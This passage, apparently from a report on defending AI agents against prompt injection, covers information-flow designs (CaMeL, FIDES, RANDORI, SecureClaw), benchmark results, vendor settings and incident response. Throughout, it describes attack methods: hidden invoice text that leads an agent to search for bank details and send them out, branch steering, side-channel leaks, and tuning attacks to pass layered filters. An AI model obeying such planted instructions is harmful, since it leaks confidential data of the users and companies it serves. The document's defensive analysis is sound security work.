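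This simple form of tracking also blocks some legitimate work. If the clerk asks the agent to match the invoice and then email the supplier about a discrepancy, that email fails both conditions too. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by controlling what the planning model reads.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent into two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, while a privileged model uses tools and never reads that text. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by names such as "email-summary-1", without seeing their contents.

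CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works. The clerk's request would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model sees the request but no invoices. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with instructions to fetch the new invoices, extract each order number and total, find the matching purchase order and report any differences.
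2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code reads the tags and allows or denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension that also checks the program before it runs, describes these tags and policies in detail.

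The hidden text reaches the quarantined model in step 3, but that model can't call any tools. The program contains no search for bank details and no email to an outsider, so neither happens. Label tracking alone let the malicious search run but blocked the email that would have leaked the results.

The tags matter when the user's own task involves sending something. CaMeL's designers give the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob a document. The agent has to find Bob's address and the document's name in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address, and the program then follows the privileged model's plan but sends the file to the attacker. Willison had not known about this flaw in his pattern. CaMeL records that the address came from the notes, so its policy can require the user's approval.

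*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the quarantined model drafts a reply to an outsider's email and text in the email causes the model to quote the user's private notes. The agent sends the reply if there are no tags, but with tags the reply counts as private because one of its inputs was private.

### FIDES hides only what it has to

The planning model in FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. It can see the results of earlier calls and adjust later ones.

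The software hides a result only if showing it would make the model's context less trusted or narrow the list of people permitted to read that context. For example, the model might see an email's trusted fields as normal text but a variable name in place of the body. It can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the contents directly, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks any later call that requires a trusted context.

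FIDES can also pass a small amount of information from untrusted text to the planning model. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the planning model receives that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting details into a hidden variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause the agent to create a false meeting, but couldn't use the yes-or-no answer to send the planning model new instructions.

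### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies on, after the researchers excluded three cases they judged the benchmark had misclassified. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the model could still reveal untrusted text and act on it.

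In the reported tests, an agent with no policy checks completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the benchmark's four groups. Under the same policy checks, FIDES completed 50% and a basic agent completed 42%. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

The previous section's tests of CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash also found a large drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL again on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. A second model also dropped to 37.5%, which suggests that the policies, not the models, set the limit. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls the drop on AgentDojo "comparatively modest", but that doesn't fit the banking results.

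In the same runs, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 did with them on. Planning before reading stopped nearly all the attacks by itself, and the checks stopped the rest, though with major drawbacks. But these figures probably understate the value of the checks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier evaluations concentrated on attacks that add actions the user never wanted. The fixed plan gives no protection against an attacker who only changes the recipient of a planned email.

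Several 2026 designs try to reduce the drawbacks of such defences. Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, which tries out its program in a simulated world and runs it on real data only once it works. Before reading anything, its planning model can also "endorse" outside data, which means declaring that the task may rely on it. With its checks on, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. However, it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. There were also so few tasks that the completion rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

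*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps confidential data away from the agent. When the agent reads an invoice, it gets a reference number and a short summary with details such as the vendor, amount and due date. To send the invoice, it has to submit a request that names the recipient. If the policy allows it, a separate program fetches the real file and sends it, but only if the request still exactly matches the approved one. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 0.64% of attacks succeeded (about 4 in 629), compared with 31% against an undefended agent. Each field in the summary can hold up to 512 characters of text, so a planted sentence might still reach the model, but it could not change an approved recipient.

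TypeGuard, from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), gives the model that reads documents more freedom than CaMeL does. That model may call tools, and the restrictions begin when it reads untrusted data.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks and model | Completed without the checks | Completed with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with labels | All four groups, GPT-4o | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | All four groups, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% |
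| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| RANDORI | Banking, GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 75% |
| TypeGuard | Slack, model not given | 71% | 38% |
| SecureClaw | All four groups, GPT-4o-mini | 70% (undefended agent) | 61% |

The rows use different models, tasks and policies, so they can't be used to rank the designs. A company whose staff mostly ask for summaries would probably lose less than one whose staff make payments.

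### Which products use information-flow control?

Microsoft has released FIDES only as an experiment for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft also describes experimental support for FIDES in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and in GitHub's own connector.

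In the worked example for Agent Framework, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can file. One report contains an instruction to open a file of secret keys and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may open the file, but the software then marks the agent's context as private and blocks the comment. As in the invoice example, the theft fails at the call that would send the data out.

Microsoft does not include Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak and ReLeak, in either account. It has published a gateway that adds labels to some of the tools agents use to access workplace email and Teams, so developers can try the method on that kind of data.

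### Simpler ways to limit an agent

A developer can get some of this protection without tracking labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text in a document can still do |
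|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, since the model never reads the document |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own file misclassified |
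| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the facts that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The agent writes a program before reading outside data, as in CaMeL | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, since this pattern guards against instructions in the prompt |

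In one of their examples, which is close to the clerk's work, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In an ordinary agent, one malicious file could redirect the whole task. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so the worst a malicious file can do is get itself sent to accounting, which the attacker could have achieved by writing a real invoice.

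Plan-then-execute gives weaker protection when the attacker is already the recipient. If a user asks the agent to reply to an email, the plan includes a reply to the sender. Hidden text in the email could make the agent add confidential information to that reply, perhaps in invisible characters. A fixed list of tool calls can't prevent this, but checking whether the recipient is allowed to read the information could.

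Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs. An agent that only matches invoices, for example, doesn't need to send email.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reduces the choice to a checklist. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

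- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of these three properties without supervision: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers changes that send nothing out.

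The clerk's agent has all three. Her company could remove A by letting the agent read only emails from trusted senders, though an attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would still get in. It could restrict C by letting the agent email only known recipients, or send only after the clerk has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session, for example by reading the web first and then having all outside communication turned off before it opens internal files.

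The rule works only if the developer recognises every way the agent can communicate. Copilot could not send email when Aim Labs found EchoLeak, so a developer might have decided that it had only A and B. It also had C, because an image in its answer could send data out.

### What exactly is guaranteed?

No wording in an outside document can make the agent send data directly to someone the policy excludes, provided the labels are correct, every tool call is checked, the policy covers every outbound path, and the checking software has no bugs. With CaMeL, the document also can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. Both protections hold even if the model believes everything the attacker writes and even if the attack is new.

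Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which actions the agent may take or the conditions for taking them. Data-flow security means that untrusted text can't corrupt the values those actions use. Splitting the agent into two models provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security, which depends on the labels and policies.

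The designers also assume that the user's own words are trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover invoice text that the clerk pastes into her request.

### When the next step depends on the document

Some tasks, such as "do what's on today's to-do list", can't be planned in advance. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right tool calls depended on what the agent found. They did in 5% of the workspace tasks, which include email, and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also expect that an email assistant will rarely need new instructions from outside text, so planning in advance may limit office assistants less than the overall scores suggest.

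Designers can let the document's contents determine which option the agent follows, as long as the planning model wrote the options beforehand. Foerster and colleagues took this furthest, with an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. Its planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write a program with a branch for everything that might appear there. These programs contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

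An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and demonstrated it with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The program included a routine step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers could not use policies to prevent this. A policy can be written for emails to outsiders, but a click at a certain point on the screen might do anything.

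The hardest case is a user who tells the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. Both successful attacks on RANDORI replaced the contents of such a file with a different payment request. CaMeL's designers found the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks they claim to stop. Garby and colleagues consider it a limit of information-flow control itself. The software can either refuse every payment based on a file or try to detect suspicious files, which means relying on filters again.

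A user's request can undo the separation between planning and reading. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, its planning model wrote a program that could turn any instruction in the file into the matching tool call. With the policy checks off, an attacker could choose the agent's actions, as in an ordinary agent.

### When the labels are wrong

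Costa and colleagues labelled a field in the AgentDojo benchmark as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. No attacks succeeded, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that a company, which has no list of future attacks, would get the labels right.

Microsoft says Agent Framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. If a mail tool were unlabelled, the framework would treat every email it returned as trusted, including those from strangers. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

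Labels based on where a file is stored can also be wrong. GitHub's connector labels content from private code collections as trusted, which is reasonable if only employees can add to them. But if the clerk saved the supplier's invoice in a company folder, and the software treated everything in that folder as trusted, the invoice's hidden text would be trusted too. So would a malicious colleague's document.

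Labelling too much data as untrusted or confidential makes the labels less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which labels spread until every piece of data has all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. Microsoft acknowledges a mild form of this in Agent Framework, where one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it.

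Costa and colleagues mention that a company could relabel a document as trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such classifiers. If an attacker's document got past the classifier, it would be labeled trusted and could then influence outbound calls.

### False answers and indirect leaks

Planted text can do harm without any forbidden call, for example by making the quarantined model report the wrong total or return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could require the contents of a call to be trusted, as well as the decision to make it. For payments, the clerk's company could follow this policy by taking account numbers only from its own supplier records, so that a number from an invoice could never reach the payment tool. The policy would not suit summaries of outsiders' emails, which have to use the outsiders'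 words.

Data can also leak through the agent's choices. If an agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above a certain level, the email reveals something about the balance even if its text is harmless. FIDES does not prevent this because its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only data that the agent copies or transforms, not what an observer can infer from the order or timing of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost every outbound call after the agent had read anything confidential.

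CaMeL tries to track choices that depend on secret data, but Garby and colleagues found ways around its tracking. In one, a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich and corrects it only if the customer's secret balance is low. The correction never runs for a rich customer, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the note, which leaks that the customer is rich.

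CaMeL can also leak data because it retries when a program fails. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one bit of a secret, and the software that handles the retries does not track labels. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, so 27 well-chosen yes-or-no tests would reveal it (log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6). An attacker would still need a program that runs the right tests, and the planning model is unlikely to write one for the clerk. These leaks make CaMeL's guarantee incomplete, but they would be hard to exploit in practice.

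The CaMeL paper named a formal proof as a crucial next step. Garby and colleagues produced one for their own system and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. The proof covers every program without endorsements that can run in their system, but it does not rule out a small leak of information through whether a program finishes.

### When the user approves everything

Most of these systems let a person override a block, and the guarantee doesn't cover what that person approves. If the software asks the clerk whether to send the contracts to an outside address and she clicks yes, the theft succeeds. Meta acknowledges that its rule can fail when users approve requests without checking them. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users may tire of approval requests, and that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison is "deeply nervous" about leaving that work to ordinary users.

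Microsoft replies that labels let the software ask for approval only when an action carries a real risk, such as showing data to someone who could not see it before. The request can also name that person and the source of the untrusted text. Agent Framework doesn't yet do this fully, since its approval message names the blocked tool and the label responsible but explains little else. When SecureClaw blocks a call, it can also suggest a safer action, such as saving the email as a draft.

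## What can an organisation do to protect the assistants it already uses?

A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT can't rebuild the assistant around information-flow control or repair the parts that failed in most of the published attacks. When Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak in 2025, it knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the theft. Microsoft controlled the classifier, the link filter, the browser policy and the display of sources.

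Customers now have more settings. In 2026, Microsoft began previewing one that keeps outside email out of Copilot's answers, which would probably have stopped EchoLeak. The table shows which of the five links in the invoice attack fall to the vendor and which fall to the customer.

| Link | What only the vendor can change | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | How well its mail filter recognises planted text | Which mailboxes have the filter |
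| Reading | How the assistant searches and converts documents | Whether it may use outside email |
| Obeying | The model, its training and the injection classifier | How broad the users' requests are, and how agents the company builds divide the work |
| Searching storage | How the search tool works | File permissions, connectors and which sites the assistant can find |
| Sending the data out | The browser policy, the sandbox and background services | Restricted modes, the actions that connected apps allow, and approval |

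### What do governments advise?

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on 1 May with five partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

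Taken literally, this advice rules out the accounts clerk's agent, because contracts and bank details are sensitive. Companies that go ahead anyway can judge the risk using a definition from David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the impact of an injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had the agent's tools. In the clerk's case, a stranger could search every file she can open and send email in her name.

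If the company couldn't accept the worst case, it should remove the assistant's file access or its ability to send data before spending time on filters. This test doesn't require an estimate of how often the model will follow planted instructions.

### Keeping outsiders' text away from the assistant

Microsoft's mail filter, Defender for Office 365, now checks emails for planted instructions before they reach the mailbox. It quarantines messages that contain them as phishing, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). Microsoft planned to release the feature generally in early September 2026, on by default and with no setup for customers with the product's Plan 2 licence. Like any injection classifier, it can quarantine harmless mail and miss instructions that resemble ordinary office requests.

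Shared mailboxes are easy to overlook. Many accounts departments receive invoices at a shared address, and Copilot can read any shared mailbox that the signed-in employee has permission to open. Office 365 IT Pros therefore suggests licensing every shared mailbox that receives outside email, which adds to the cost.

Another control stops Copilot from using any email from outside the company, regardless of its wording. It is a rule in Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) software, which restricts what people and programs may do with company data. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also applies to email that arrived before the company switched it on, so it can block a malicious message that has been in a mailbox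 for months.

The rule is off by default and still in preview. Microsoft (2026) originally planned a general release for July 2026. Office 365 IT Pros now expects it in late January 2027, while Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* gives February.

The rule would seriously disrupt the work of someone like the clerk, because Copilot would no longer have access to her suppliers' emails. She could save the invoice and upload it herself, but the rule covers only email, so the hidden text would reach the model anyway. AgentFlayer's document also got into ChatGPT through a user's upload. A company that adopts the rule therefore has to give staff another safe way to process outside documents, or they may upload malicious ones themselves.

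Microsoft says the rule compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains and doesn't inspect the message. An email that an attacker sends from a colleague's hijacked mailbox would pass. A supplier's email that a colleague forwards would presumably pass too. The check can also be too strict, since it treats a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account as an outsider.

Executives have access to valuable files and may not need Copilot to read outside email, so a company could apply the rule only to them. Office 365 IT Pros recommends doing this with an administrative unit, a defined group of accounts. According to Microsoft's documentation, DLP policies for Copilot don't support administrative units, but Asböck reports that an administrator can choose which users a policy covers. A company should test whether it can limit the rule this way before relying on it.

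### Removing text that people can't see

Microsoft's search indexes hidden text in emails and attachments, so that text is available to Copilot. If a company processes incoming documents with its own software, it can remove hidden text first. One method is to turn each page into an image and extract the words with character recognition. This removes white text on a white page, because the image contains only what a person could see.

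The clerk might then get wrong figures, because character recognition can mistake a 3 for an 8. The conversion also loses spreadsheet formulas and the image descriptions that blind employees use. Text too faint for people to see may also survive if the software can detect it.

Removing hidden text does not stop visible instructions. An attacker could put the request in the terms and conditions on page four, where the clerk is unlikely to read it. EchoLeak worded its instructions as if they were addressed to the employee, and that disguise works just as well in visible text.

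Vendors can also remove risky formatting. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft changed Copilot to strip embedded images and the less common form of link from external content. They warn that attackers can encode instructions in other ways, so the filtering needs regular updates.

### Reducing what the assistant can find

The most dependable control at the search stage is to remove access that employees don't need, since the agent can open only what the employee using it can. This also limits the damage from a stolen password. But someone has to review old sharing links and groups, and employees may lose access to files they later need.

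Permissions also grow over time. The six agencies describe an invented company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Regular permission reviews would have left the attacker with less access.

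Connectors need the same review. An agent that matches invoices to purchase orders does not need to search the company's chat messages or code. Removing a connector blocks the assistant's access to everything behind it, but employees may respond by copying files into a place the assistant can still search.

A large company may need months to correct its permissions. In the meantime, it can use Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that keeps files on its most sensitive SharePoint sites out of the search results that Copilot uses. Employees with permission can still open the files directly.

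Until 2026, Copilot could still find a file on a site hidden by this setting if an employee had recently viewed, edited or shared the file. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft began closing this gap in the summer. Microsoft is retiring an older tool, Restricted SharePoint Search, by 31 January 2027, so companies that use it will have to move to this setting. A later update to Berry's *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (2024) notes that there is no migration path.

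Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that hiding sites gives Copilot less information to use, which can make its answers incomplete or inaccurate. It recommends hiding only selected high-risk sites. Hiding sites this way does not change permissions, so it may not restrict another company's assistant that reaches SharePoint through its own connector.

Companies can also give files sensitivity labels such as "Highly Confidential" and set a DLP rule that stops Copilot from using the contents of any file or email with that label. The rule works only if someone has labelled the file correctly, and Microsoft says it doesn't cover emails sent before 2025, calendar invitations, or files stored outside SharePoint and OneDrive. A blocked file's title can still appear in an answer's citations. Titles can be sensitive too. SearchLeak, for example, stole an email's subject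 line.

### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that sends

The six agencies recommend defining separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear limits on each. A customer can't split Copilot this way, but can separate the roles in agents it builds itself. In the clerk's office, one agent could read invoices without being able to search files or send mail. Another could look up purchase orders and write to suppliers without seeing any invoices.

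The protection depends on what the reading agent can pass to the second agent. If it can pass free text, it can pass the attacker's instructions, and the second agent may trust them more because they come from another agent, as seemed to happen in the Enron mailbox test.

The company could allow only three fields, for the supplier's number, the order number and the amount. Ordinary software would check that each contains a number of the right length. An attacker could still use the planted text to falsify the amount, but the fields would have no room for a request for bank details. But the second agent also couldn't answer a supplier's question about a late delivery, because it would never see the question.

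### Restricting the ways out

ChatGPT has a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as deterministic, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Administrators of business accounts can turn it on for chosen employees.

The restrictions cover features that several of the published attacks used. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT may no longer display images in ordinary answers, which is how AgentFlayer leaked data. Deep Research, which ShadowLeak used, is unavailable. Web browsing uses only saved copies of pages, so ChatGPT can't contact an attacker's live site by browsing.

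Employees using the restricted mode lose some of the product's most useful features, including agent mode and the ability to download files for analysis. Search results may also be out of date. OpenAI says the restricted mode isn't intended for everyone, so a company might reserve it for finance staff and executives.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model and causing a wrong answer. It also leaves ChatGPT's memory on, so an instruction like ZombieAgent's could stay there. In company-managed accounts, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so the administrator has to decide which actions each app may take.

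OpenAI recommends against enabling an action in ChatGPT unless the administrator is sure that no outsider will see the result. Suppose the clerk's company trusts its document service and lets ChatGPT add comments there. If she shares a document with a supplier, the supplier can read any comment on it, including one that contains another company's prices. An attacker could therefore receive data through a service that the company trusts.

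Copilot's customers have fewer options. One DLP rule stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains sensitive information such as a card number, but it checks only the text the user types. The clerk's request to match some invoices contains nothing sensitive, and bank details Copilot found later would not trigger the rule.

### Asking a person to approve

The six agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as outgoing network connections. They also say that the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. An agent that believed what the invoice said would see no reason to ask for approval.

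Human approval can stop an attack that has got past every filter, if the person notices something is wrong. The guidance gives no figures for how often that happens. Both Meta and CaMeL's designers doubt that users will always check.

The number of approval requests probably matters a great deal. Suppose a clerk approves 30 outgoing emails a day, 220 days a year, and one email in the year is malicious. She has to catch one request in 6,600, after months in which every request was fine. If the software asks for approval only when the recipient is new, she might see 100 requests a year. She would have time to read each one, and it would appear because the address was unfamiliar.

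The request also has to include details such as the recipient's full address, the names of the attached files and the fact that the agent has just read an invoice from outside the company. Even then, the clerk might approve a message to a plausible "compliance" address.

Approval also covers only the actions that the software recognises as sending data, so a rule about emails would have missed EchoLeak's image.

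### Recording what the agent had read

When an employee uses Copilot, Microsoft's audit log records the person, the time and the files or emails that Copilot opened. For each item, the log also records details such as the sensitivity label and whether the injection classifier detected an attack. This requires no extra setup if the company already has auditing turned on.

After the invoice attack, the log could show that Copilot opened the invoice, two purchase orders, a contract and a file of bank details, but none of the listed fields records which item led Copilot to open another. The injection flag would help only if the classifier had caught the planted text, in which case the attack would probably have failed.

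A company that builds its own agents can keep a better record by storing the inputs and result of every tool call, along with the source of each item in the context window at the time. If the supplier's invoice was the only item that mentioned bank details, it probably prompted the search for them. This is strong evidence but not proof, especially if the context contained 30 documents.

The six agencies warn that such logs can become very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find anything useful in them. They also contain confidential text, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the original files. The agencies advise running agents in environments where they can't write to the logs. Otherwise, an agent could follow planted instructions to delete evidence of the attack.

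Alerts based on volume are unlikely to catch a careful attacker. In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Copilot incidents. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that the playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as unusual. An attack like EchoLeak needs only one question, so it can stay below that threshold, and heavy users can exceed it innocently.

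### How much do several layers help?

Suppose a company has three controls that miss 10%, 20% and 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002

or 0.2%. But an attack that fools one control may be better than average at fooling the others. Suppose that attacks which pass the first control then pass the second 60% of the time, and those that pass both get through the third 70% of the time. The share is now

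0.10 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.042

or 4.2%, which is 21 times as many.

The company could easily miss this if it tested each control separately, because the second control misses 200 of 1,000 attacks, or 20%, in both calculations. In the second calculation, 60 of those 200 come from the 100 attacks that passed the first control, and the other 140 come from the 900 that the first control stopped. The company would have to test the whole system to see the difference.

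Attackers create this kind of correlation when they practise on the whole system in their own account. They then send the clerk a version of the invoice that has already passed every filter there.

Even independent filters offer limited protection against this. If each new version has a 0.2% chance of passing all three controls, the chance that at least one of 1,000 versions passes is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

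or 86%. AI agents can write and test that many versions. If the filters give the same verdict each time they see the same text, the successful version will then work on every company with the same setup.

It helps to combine controls that fail for different reasons. A mail filter, an injection classifier and the model's own training all rely on wording, so a well-written malicious invoice can get past all of them. File permissions and a rule that limits email to known suppliers apply regardless of wording. An attacker practising in another account also can't easily learn a particular company's permissions or approved recipients.

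These controls can still fail together if one administrator account manages the permissions, the mail rules and the logs. An attacker who takes over that account can defeat all three.

### What to do after a suspected leak

If the clerk notices that her assistant has emailed a contract to an address she doesn't know, closing the chat isn't enough. Reprompt and one of the ReLeak attacks could still send data out afterwards.

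The company should first disconnect the assistant from the employee's mail, files and other services, and save the conversation before anyone deletes it. It should also withdraw the assistant's permission in each connected service so that nobody can reconnect it by accident. These steps stop new searches but can't recover data that has already been sent out. If the assistant created any files during the conversation, the company should isolate them, because a link inside a file could send data out when other software processes it.

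Any passwords or API keys in the files the assistant read need replacing straight away, because an attacker can use a key within minutes, while an investigation may take days. Microsoft's playbook says that exposed credentials need fixing even if nobody has found signs that they were used. Bank details are harder to change, so the company should warn its bank and suppliers to expect forged payment requests.

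The investigators next need to find the invoice containing the planted text, remove it from the clerk's mailbox and check whether other employees received a copy. If it stays in place, another assistant may retrieve it. The DLP rule against outside email can help contain an attack on Copilot because it covers old messages, but Microsoft says a change to a DLP policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

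The assistant's memory may also contain the attacker's instructions. Changing the clerk's password won't remove them, as Varonis found with CoSnitch. The company should copy the memory as evidence and then clear it. If the clerk used a personal assistant with a work account connected, she may have to do this herself, because the company's administrators probably can't see its memory.

To work out what the attacker could have taken, investigators can follow Microsoft's playbook (2026), which advises establishing who used the assistant, when and through which service, then listing what it opened, and only then interpreting the security alerts. The list of opened files gives a reasonable estimate of the possible loss, but investigators should also count everything in the conversation. The audit log doesn't contain the full text of prompts and answers, so they have to get that from Microsoft's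 separate tools for searching stored content.

Some of this evidence exists only if the company arranged for it in advance. Microsoft's audit system can also record the use of other companies' AI products, but only if the customer turns on a paid feature first, and it keeps those records for 180 days. If the data left from the vendor's servers, the vendor may have the only record of where it went, so the company should contact the vendor early.

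The six agencies recommend testing the response to an incident before one happens. A company could plant a harmless instruction in a test invoice to find a file of invented bank details. Staff would then use the logs to work out which document caused the assistant's search, and measure how long they take to cut the assistant off.
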